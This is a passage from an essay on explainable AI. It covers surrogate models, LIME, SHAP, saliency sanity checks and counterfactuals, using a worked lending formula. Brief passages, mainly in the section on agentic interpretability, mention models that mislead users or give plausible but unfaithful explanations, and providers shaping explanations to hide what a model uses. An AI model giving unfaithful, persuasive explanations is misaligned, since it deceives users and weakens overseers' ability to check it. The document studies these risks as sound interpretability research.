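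Her argument relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that each person's thoughts remain private, and that a listener forms their own thoughts in response to the speaker's words rather than receiving the speaker's, as we tend to imagine. On this view, communication normally takes place between people who cannot see into each other's minds.

If the listener doesn't follow, she may ask for an explanation, which is a further communication reformulated to suit her question. It need not disclose anything about the speaker's neurons, or even what he was thinking when he acted, since people often act first and put their reasons into words only when somebody asks. Esposito infers that machines could work the same way. After a model produces a result, a separate process could explain it to the user, and might use different information from the model's.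 Designers would then not have to make a model simpler or less accurate to explain it.

Esposito says that an explanation succeeds if the recipient "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". The letter that falsely cites the applicant's income as the reason for the refusal passes this test. She can respond by asking what income would be high enough, object that the lender has overlooked her part-time earnings, or elaborate by explaining that her salary will rise in the spring. But the lender's formula doesn't use income, so nothing she writes about her income can change her score of 80. An accurate letter about the joint effect of her missed payment and her debt might do worse on this test if she found it harder to follow.

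Esposito acknowledges that people may not use a successful explanation in the right way. Her criterion still fails here, because the applicant used the letter sensibly and the fault is in the letter. Esposito also wants explanations to let people control and contest what machines do. The applicant could argue with the lender, but could not contest its actual grounds for refusing her.

Any theory that judges explanations by their effect on the audience has to explain what is wrong with producing that effect by whatever means work. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours theories of this type, but asks why developers who only wanted doctors to trust an AI's cancer diagnoses shouldn't offer them a "hypnotizing explanation". It responds by looking for standards that take account of the audience without being purely subjective.

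A longer exchange could expose the false letter. If the lender enters the applicant's full income and her score doesn't change, the lender will have to give another reason or admit that it was wrong. Her objection then works as a simple test of whether the explanation is faithful to the system. This suggests amending Esposito's criterion to require both that the recipient can object and that someone checks her objection against the system and tells her what happened.

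### Learning about a model by talking to it

Language models make it easier to put explanation as conversation into practice. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should help people understand it, the way a good teacher helps a student. Over several turns, the model would build up a picture of what its user knows and where she is confused, and use it to offer clarifications and suggest things to explore, sometimes before she asked. She would in turn come to understand the model better. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal workings.

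Researchers have taught chess grandmasters some concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. As an example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could also hold a conversation. It might detect that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, and then set puzzles that gradually introduced a new concept. Their paper is a proposal rather than a report of results.

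Kim and colleagues say that the approach may sacrifice completeness, because a conversation can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead its user. Mechanistic interpretability aims at precise and exhaustive accounts of a network's mechanisms, so that researchers can reliably detect things like deception. Kim and colleagues think this is harder to achieve from inputs and outputs alone, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses. In 2025, they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to learn what they could from cooperative models before that changed.

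Even if a model is cooperative, its picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, as Kim and colleagues note. Information about what the user already believes would help the model pitch an explanation at the right level, but could also help it produce one that is plausible to her and unfaithful. Such methods are also difficult to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations will be the same. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users for some tests, and measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end for other people to check and criticise.

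*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes predictive models designed to be interpretable by AI agents rather than people. It tests them with language models as the readers, and acknowledges that it is unclear how well these tests measure what a human could understand. On the human-centred account, such a model becomes transparent to a person only if an agent's report gives her the understanding she needs, and she must then rely on that report being faithful.

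Kim and colleagues also suggest combining conversation with inspection. Researchers would question a model while altering its internal states, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery to find out what each region does. The model would have to explain the resulting changes in its behaviour. If its explanation conflicted with what the researchers knew they had altered, they would have a reason to doubt it that conversation alone could not have given them.

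## Arguments over whether an approximate explanation makes a system transparent

Páez recommends explaining a complex model through a surrogate that is as faithful to it as possible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on such explanations for decisions about matters like parole or medical treatment. She writes that they "must be wrong", because a surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. Any less faithful surrogate misdescribes the original in some cases.

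Suppose that the lender keeps its formula secret and publishes this surrogate, where m is again a missed payment and d is high debt:

score = 40m + 30d

The surrogate gives the four kinds of applicant scores of 0, 30, 40 and 70, whereas the formula gives 10, 20, 30 and 80. With the cut-off at 50, the surrogate reaches the same decisions as the formula, even though all its scores are wrong. In the formula, a missed payment adds 20 points for someone with low debt and 60 for someone with high debt, but readers of the surrogate would think it always adds 40.

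Rudin also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If people can't be certain whether a given explanation is correct, she says, they can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the original model either. This argument is weaker than the dilemma, because the lender's staff can run both models on an applicant's file and withhold the explanation whenever the two disagree. But this check doesn't show whether the surrogate reached the right answer for the right reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

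Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, and that its scores vary with race only because age and criminal history do. If so, a surrogate model could use race to predict the scores accurately but misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. She proposes that researchers call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

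This problem also affects the other side of Rudin's dilemma. A surrogate could match the original's output in every case and still work differently, like the two small networks that give every applicant the same score by different calculations. The lender could use the surrogate in place of its model, as Rudin says, but that would not make the original model transparent on the mechanistic account.

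### Explanations that claim less

The dilemma applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. But a counterfactual explanation such as "With low debt you would have scored 30" is exactly true of the lender's formula, although it leaves out most of what the formula does.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes a similar point against Durán and Jongsma, who argue that explanation tools lead to an infinite regress. They argue that someone who uses a tool to understand a black box has no reason to believe the tool's explanation until she has an explanation of the tool, and so on. Buijsman replies that counterfactual explanations correctly identify the smallest changes that would alter an output, given some measure of how large a change is. He sees no regress there, but grants that these explanations do not make the algorithm transparent.

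Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals. One is that the smallest change may differ from person to person. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, when she could more easily have raised her income. Another is that people often have to combine a score with facts that the model never received. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it was left out. Knowing which inputs would have changed the score doesn't help them decide how much weight to give a fact that was never an input.

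She proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks entered 1 per cent of them wrongly, over half of the forms would contain a mistake. A machine-learning program found three rules that performed about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else.

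Where a model like this exists, nobody has to settle for an approximate explanation. Rudin's evidence is mostly about structured data, such as tables of ages and arrests, and gives no reason to expect that a three-rule model could replace a chatbot. She acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make some of those models more interpretable without losing accuracy.

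### The charge of false understanding

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) focus more on how explanations affect their readers. A surrogate learns only to imitate the black box's predictions, so the reasons it produces need not be the black box's actual reasons, or have any causal connection with them. Doctors who read these explanations are likely to believe falsely that they understand the black box better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", and therefore describe the benefit of such explanations as "fool's gold".

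A post-hoc explanation may not show how the black box works because of the way surrogates learn. The charge also depends on a psychological prediction that doctors will believe the explanation does show this. Babic and colleagues base that prediction on general human weaknesses, such as a tendency to weave facts into misleading stories and to defer to automated systems. If they are right, a bad explanation is worse than none. The applicant who receives the false letter about her income would be better off without it, because she would at least know that she didn't know why the lender refused her.

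They also doubt that explanations help hold anyone accountable. After a medical error, an investigator who relied on approximate reasons might look for the cause in the wrong place. Modern systems often have several opaque components, so she would have to piece together several approximations.

They make an exception for researchers, who may find it useful to generate hypotheses about a black box from many approximations and then test them. So they do not deny that an explanation can be evidence about a mechanism. They object to regulators who would require explanations before approving a device, and to doctors who would take explanations at face value.

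Babic and colleagues want regulators to put less weight on explanations and more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Many physicians prescribe a drug without knowing how its trials were designed, because they trust the regulator that approved it. Babic and colleagues think doctors could rely on a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms in the same way. Trials could make such a program trustworthy without making it transparent. But if a system decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they want an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires people to know the procedure in advance.

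They also suggest letting users ask for the system's output on altered inputs. Some post-hoc methods collect their data in much the same way, but a doctor who tests altered inputs herself sees the black box's actual output for each one instead of an approximation.

### Models that are false in useful ways

These criticisms can be combined into one argument with three premises:

- An explanation model computes a different function from the original.
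- It is imperfectly faithful, so its predictions sometimes differ from the original's.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Some philosophers accept that explanation models are imperfect and differ from the systems they explain, but deny that this prevents understanding. They point out that scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations of the thing under study. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas. It falsely treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for their interactions and is accurate in a wider range of conditions, but a student who learns only the simpler law understands something about gases that she didn't before.

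Biologists make even less realistic assumptions when they explain why vampire bats regurgitate blood to feed others that have failed to find a meal. They model the sharing as a repeated game between two bats in an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how returning favours benefits a bat in the long run.

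LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method, can be defended in the same way. It makes many altered copies of a case, such as a loan application with a different salary or debt, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, giving more importance to the copies that most resemble the original. The user sees a chart of the details that mattered most. The black box doesn't actually compute a weighted sum, so LIME's explanation is a simplification, like treating molecules as if they didn't attract each other.

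Not every false model is a useful idealisation, since anyone can invent one that is simple and wrong. A good one must first fit the observations and make useful predictions in the range where people apply it. Its departures from the truth should also have certain benefits:

- Simplification. They make the model simple enough for its users to follow.
- Flagging. They mark something as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value. A competent user of the gas law knows that molecules attract each other, so she takes the zero to mean that she can neglect the attraction. LIME does something similar when it greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference.
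- Focus. They leave out causes that do matter, so that users can see the one they are asking about. LIME concentrates on small changes, and these are often the ones that a loan applicant could make.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar comparison with the frictionless planes of physics and the perfectly rational agents of economics. Citing the philosopher Emily Sullivan, he suggests that requiring explanations to be fully faithful may even be a disadvantage in science.

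The idealisation argument is a good answer to the claim that an inexact explanation can't provide any understanding. It is less clear that the argument establishes transparency, even if transparency means being understandable to the people concerned. An explanation may let a person understand one decision without understanding the model that made it, in which case the system would be explainable to her but not transparent.

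### Whether the recipient can tell

Consider a customer with low debt and no missed payments, who asks the lender how it works out her score. A program that changed one detail of her file at a time would arrive at this explanation:

score = 10 + 20m + 10d

This is correct for everyone who has at most one of the two problems. But it gives only 40 for someone with both, while the actual formula gives 80, so the customer would wrongly conclude that she could miss a payment, run up a high debt and still get a loan.

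The explanation is a good idealisation in that it is simple and accurate close to the customer's own case. It would be safe if the lender told her that it covers only one change at a time, but the lender doesn't. A physics student knows that molecules attract each other and can recognise when a model ignores this, but the customer doesn't know that the lender adds points for a combination of problems, so she won't notice that the explanation leaves these points out.

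The recipient of an explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether it is a good idealisation. If it is, she can still learn from it, as students learn the gas law without repeating the experiments behind it. But a bad explanation might look just as convincing to her.

Developers are better able to check whether the features in an explanation affected the output. Peters says they can hide those features and see if the model performs worse, change one feature while keeping the rest the same, or compare the results of several explanation methods. He thinks no method is foolproof but that several together can provide strong support. Patients and loan applicants usually have neither the access nor the training for this, so they have to rely on someone else to do the checks and tell them where the explanation stops being accurate.

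Biologists also know about the evolution of bats only through imperfect models, but they cannot rerun evolution. Engineers can rerun a network on any input and alter any value inside it, so comparing AI with biology counts against untested explanations of networks. Philosophers who defend idealisation concede that current explanation methods often disagree about which features matter, and that adversaries can fool some of them. If they are right, good idealisations of AI systems may be uncommon at present.

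### Benefits that survive an inexact explanation

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a black box's reasoning. It argues that they can still help doctors gain a functional understanding of the system, make more accurate decisions with it, and better justify those decisions.

Different kinds of error undermine different benefits. Functional understanding includes being able to predict how a system's output will change with its input, and Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations improved this ability. An explanation can help people make such predictions even if it is wrong about the mechanism, but not if it is wrong about the outputs. The customer who expects a score of 40 has therefore misunderstood the system even at the functional level.

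An explanation can improve people's decisions without showing them how the model works. In another study they cite, radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when its predictions came with highlighted areas on the X-rays than when they saw the predictions alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This benefits patients, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined program with random markings shows that people can learn when to trust a model from signals that contain no information about how it works.

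Justification is a harder case. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his own role, but says there is no money for it. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but they admit that such a justification can't reliably guide anyone's actions, because the manager would still refuse if the money appeared. The applicant with the letter about her income has the same problem. An inexact explanation may help a doctor defend a decision, but a patient who wants to know what would have changed it needs an explanation that is accurate on that point.

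They do not claim transparency as a benefit. They reject the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They also recommend training clinicians, monitoring systems after release, and doing further work on mechanistic interpretability. Like Esposito, they can therefore defend explanations without claiming that the system becomes transparent. A proponent of the human-centred account could go further and count the doctor's functional understanding as a gain in transparency, if that was what she needed.

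### Explaining the design instead of the output

A highlighted X-ray shows a doctor which features influenced a system's output, and a counterfactual does the same for a loan applicant, but neither shows whether decisions should be based on those features. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, consider this the main limitation of post-hoc explanations. An applicant who learns that less debt would have got her the loan has to assume that lenders are justified in judging people by their debts.

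Explanations of single decisions can also mislead people about fairness. If a lender discriminates by race through postcodes, race will not appear in any counterfactual. Conversely, a counterfactual might show that an applicant of another race would have got a different decision, even though the designers used race to make the system's errors more equal between groups.

Loi and colleagues propose explaining the system as something that people designed for a purpose, much as one might explain that a chair has four legs to keep it stable. Their main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its owners and the system's vendor would have to provide:

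- Value transparency: what the system is for and what else it must respect. Here the aim is to prevent an attack, while treating visitors fairly and not disrupting the event.
- Translation transparency: how the designers turned those aims into quantities. They might count admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and define fairness as equal error rates across racial and gender groups.
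- Performance transparency: how well the system meets those measures, on what test data and under what conditions, such as good lighting.
- Consistency transparency: proof that the operators apply the same rules to everyone. A hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery breaks this condition if it makes an exception for the head physician's son.

They call all of this "design publicity", and it is meant to give critics something specific to dispute. For example, security experts could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. An explanation of why the system stopped one particular visitor would not have revealed the grounds for that objection.

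Loi and colleagues say that this kind of explanation is more abstract than a mechanistic one. It serves a version of the human-centred account in which the public needs to understand the system and judges it impartially. The official who suspects the lender of discrimination would find the error rates for different groups very useful, but the refused applicant would not learn from them what to do about her debt.

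A description of the design is also limited to what the designers intended and what they thought to test. It would have missed CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, which its engineers had not intended and ordinary tests had not predicted. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of the paper also titled *Transparency as design publicity*, recommends keeping post-hoc explanations as part of the approach, to check for things that may have gone wrong. This would give them roughly the role Babic and colleagues allow them in research.

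### Which premises need experiments

Rudin's argument about COMPAS shows, without any experiment, that imitating a model's outputs does not make the model transparent on the mechanistic account. On the human-centred account, however, whether explanations make systems transparent depends partly on how readers respond to them. Babic and colleagues expect explanations to give readers false confidence, whereas defenders of idealisation expect good explanations to provide real understanding. Researchers could test these predictions by giving doctors explanations of a model, then asking them to predict its output for new patients and to say how sure they are. Doctors who became more confident but no more accurate would have gained only ersatz understanding.

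The more modest claim that an explanation is partial evidence about the mechanism fits with both the idealisation argument and Babic and colleagues' exception for researchers. A method provides such evidence only if the features it picks out influence the output, which researchers have to test by changing those features. They also have to measure how often a surrogate disagrees with its original, since Rudin's figure of 90 per cent is only an illustration.

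Hatherley and colleagues' defence, design publicity, and the proposal to rely on clinical trials all bear on whether people need to know the mechanism. The answer may depend on the task as well as the explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 paper on detecting fake reviews, warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people to classify texts. Explanations reliably improved people's judgements of whether hotel reviews were deceptive, but most added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative.

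## Tests of explanations that score input features

Whether an approximate explanation is accurate enough to be useful depends on the method and the model, so researchers have had to test particular methods. Many of these tests concern feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The lender's formula is small enough that anyone can calculate these numbers by hand and compare them with everything the formula does.

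### How the methods arrive at their numbers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs on altered copies of one case. The refused applicant's file has only four possible versions, with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 80. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is 40m + 30d. The 40 is the average score with a missed payment (55) minus the average without one (15). This is the surrogate that matched all of the lender's decisions although it got every score wrong. It accounts for 86 per cent of the variance in the scores, but omits the interaction, which is the extra 40 points for having both problems.

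LIME would normally give less weight to the less similar copies. If each change to the applicant's file cuts a copy's weight to a third of what it was, the fit gives 50 for the missed payment and 40 for the debt. Neither pair of numbers is a mistake. As Mittelstadt explains in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a local approximation is accurate only for one "slice" of a model, and its designer has to trade the size of the slice against how simple and insightful the approximation is.

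In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a gain that several players produce together. The calculation starts from a reference applicant with no missed payment and low debt, who scores 10, and switches to the refused applicant's details one at a time. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 20 points and the debt then adds 50. If the debt comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 60. Each input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 40 for the missed payment and 30 for the debt. These add up to the 70-point difference between the two applicants' scores.

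For n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference data. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so the missed payment gets ½(30 − 10) + ½(80 − 20) = 40.

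Seven inputs have 128 combinations and 20 have over a million, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP run the model on inputs that may be unlike any real case. For example, an altered file might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

Shapley values are popular partly because no other attribution method has all four of the properties that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists. The values add up to the gap between the output and the reference, inputs with identical effects get equal values, an input with no effect gets 0, and when two models are added together, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models. These are reasonable requirements for dividing up a total, but they do not guarantee that the applicant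 learns what she wants to know. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so an applicant with exactly average debt gets 0 for debt, even if the model gives debt a large weight.

For images, the inputs are pixels, and a saliency map shades each pixel according to its score. The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. If m and d could vary smoothly, the gradient of the lender's formula would be 20 + 40d for the missed payment and 10 + 40m for the debt, so the applicant's scores would be 60 and 50. Other saliency methods adapt the gradient:

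- Gradient-times-input multiplies it by the input's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, and multiplies the average by the distance between the baseline and the input. For the applicant, starting from m = d = 0, it gives 40 and 30, the same as SHAP.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals while tracing the output back through the network.
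- GradCAM shows where in the image the network's last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of position, responded to patterns that favour the chosen class. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

### What a counterfactual adds

A program that produces counterfactual explanations searches for a case close to the applicant's that gets a different decision, and reports the differences. Two such cases each differ from hers in a single feature, the first in having low debt and the second in having no missed payment.

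Suppose that a rival lender uses the formula 10 + 40m + 30d.

| | Lender | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 80 (refuse) | 80 (refuse) |
| Shapley value of missed payment | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value of high debt | 30 | 30 |
| Score if she clears her debt | 30 (accept) | 50 (refuse) |
| Score without the missed payment | 20 (accept) | 40 (accept) |

The applicant's score and its Shapley values are the same at the lender and its rival. But if she spends a year clearing her debt, the lender will accept her and the rival will refuse her again. The statement that she would have got the loan with low debt is true only of the lender, so it gives her the information that the Shapley values lack.

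*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) attributes the difference to what each method explains. SHAP compares one prediction with a background population, whereas a counterfactual concerns a move from one case to another. The paper argues that an explanation of such a move must account for interactions unless the model is a plain sum. In the lender's formula, the 70 points consist of 20 for the missed payment alone, 10 for the debt alone and 40 for the combination. Shapley values hide this breakdown by giving half of the 40 to each input. Someone who saw the three amounts separately could tell the lender from its rival, whose amounts are 40, 30 and 0. With 20 inputs, however, there are 190 possible pairs to report, as well as larger combinations.

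Counterfactuals also become more numerous as models grow. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) studied the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. With a common type of black-box model, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Which one counts as closest depends on how the program measures distance, for instance how many euros of debt it treats as equal to one year of age.

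### Whether the explanation depends on the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran the tests on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

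One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. It did this to Inception v3 in 17 stages and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as more parameters were replaced. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change, even after all the learned parameters had been replaced.

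The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the bird's outline stays visible even if the gradient is random.

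In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, which they did with over 95 per cent accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of each digit as evidence for the network's answer, so they would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the labels were random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model, produces strikingly similar images.

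Bordt and colleagues found a similar problem with SHAP on tables of data. They trained one classifier on records of breast tumours to 96 per cent accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which classifier had been trained on random labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the task. When a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a map may fall on the digit whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so that they knew where an accurate map should point. On these images, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. The original failures show that Guided Backpropagation can produce convincing maps when the network has learned nothing,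 but they do not establish that the method is always insensitive to the model.

Researchers still use the parameter test to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and found that the maps before and after randomisation had little in common. The paper infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot establish this. A program that used the network's parameters to scatter random specks over the image would also pass, because new parameters would produce different specks.

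### When methods disagree

People who use these tools at work often see several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all knew that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

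Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

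In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the defendants' data. When they had to choose between explanations that disagreed, about a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuitions better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations but gives little evidence that they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were.

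The lending example shows that two methods can disagree without either making an error. All of these numbers are correct for the same applicant and the same formula:

| Method | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all versions of the file weighted equally | 40 | 30 |
| LIME, each change cuts the weight to a third | 50 | 40 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has neither problem | 40 | 30 |
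| SHAP, compared with someone who has missed a payment but has low debt | 0 | 50 |
| Gradient | 60 | 50 |

Changing the reference applicant changes even the order of importance. If the refused applicant and the reference applicant have both missed a payment, the missed payment can't account for any difference between their scores, so the explanation attributes all of it to the refused applicant's debt.

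*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods should be expected to agree only if they treat absent features in the same way and use the same baseline, path and kind of altered copies of the input. A gradient map and SHAP compute different quantities, so a difference between them is not evidence that either is wrong. This answers the objection that the methods must be unreliable because they conflict, but it does not help the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study, who needed to know which quantity was relevant to their decision.

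Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP and found that different types of model can get different attributions even when their predictions agree. Bordt and colleagues had already found this with a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that agreed on 94 per cent of cases. Models that work differently should have different explanations, but the differences are a problem for anyone who treats the attributions as facts about borrowers or patients.

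*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every pair). Suppose nearly everyone with high debt has also missed a payment. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on debt, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on missed payments. A ranking that put the two features in the same order for both models would be wrong about one of them. The paper does not attribute this problem to SHAP's calculations, and it does not rule out a faithful ranking for one particular model.

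### Whether attributions can answer "what if" questions

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of 0 as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is generally valid. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

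- The method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the baseline data lie outside that neighbourhood.
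- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose that a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases, and has a rule for deciding this from the attribution alone. The theorem bounds how well any such rule can do:

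specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the probability that the rule correctly identifies a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. No rule can guarantee a better trade-off than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin, which gives ½ for both.

The proof uses the fact that a complete method has to account for the model's behaviour far from the case. Suppose a model scores people only on how much they owe, and the baseline is a person with no debt, who scores 30. In one version, the score rises steadily to 80 at a debt of $10,000. In another, it climbs to 90 at $8,000 and then falls steadily to 80 at $10,000. For someone who owes $10,000, a complete method attributes 50 points to debt in both versions. Paying off $1,000 would lower her score to 75 in the first version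 but raise it to 85 in the second. The lender and its rival present the same kind of problem, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them because their inputs take only two values.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a lender is unlikely to use a model that penalises people for paying off debt. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined a simple family of curves and showed that, on average, the attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing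 on images.

In the lending example, the gradient also gives the right answer where SHAP doesn't. Its value of 50 for debt is exactly what the applicant would save by clearing the debt, and its value for the rival's formula would be 30. The gradient is right here because the lender's formula is a straight line in each input separately, but it can be wrong about larger changes in more complicated models.

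*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses small models to support the doubts about SHAP. Only one feature in each model is relevant to the prediction, but its exact SHAP score is 0, so better sampling would not help.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The check would never report a dependence that does not exist, and would detect a real one over 90 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the model's output cannot change too abruptly, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features. The check also requires access to the model, which applicants and patients rarely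 have.

### When the giver and the receiver have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. An engineer looking for errors in her own firm's model is in a cooperative context, because she wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue is in an adversarial one, because it gains from an explanation that the applicant can't contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions fail in adversarial contexts, even if the bank follows a recognised method.

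Their argument begins with the bank's many choices: it can select the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and, among equally accurate models, the model itself. In the lending example, the bank could use a reference applicant who has missed a payment and truthfully report a SHAP value of 0 for the missed payment. It could instead give a counterfactual, telling the applicant only that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. This is true but useless to her, and it leaves out her debt. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that providers can also make explanations hide what a model uses.

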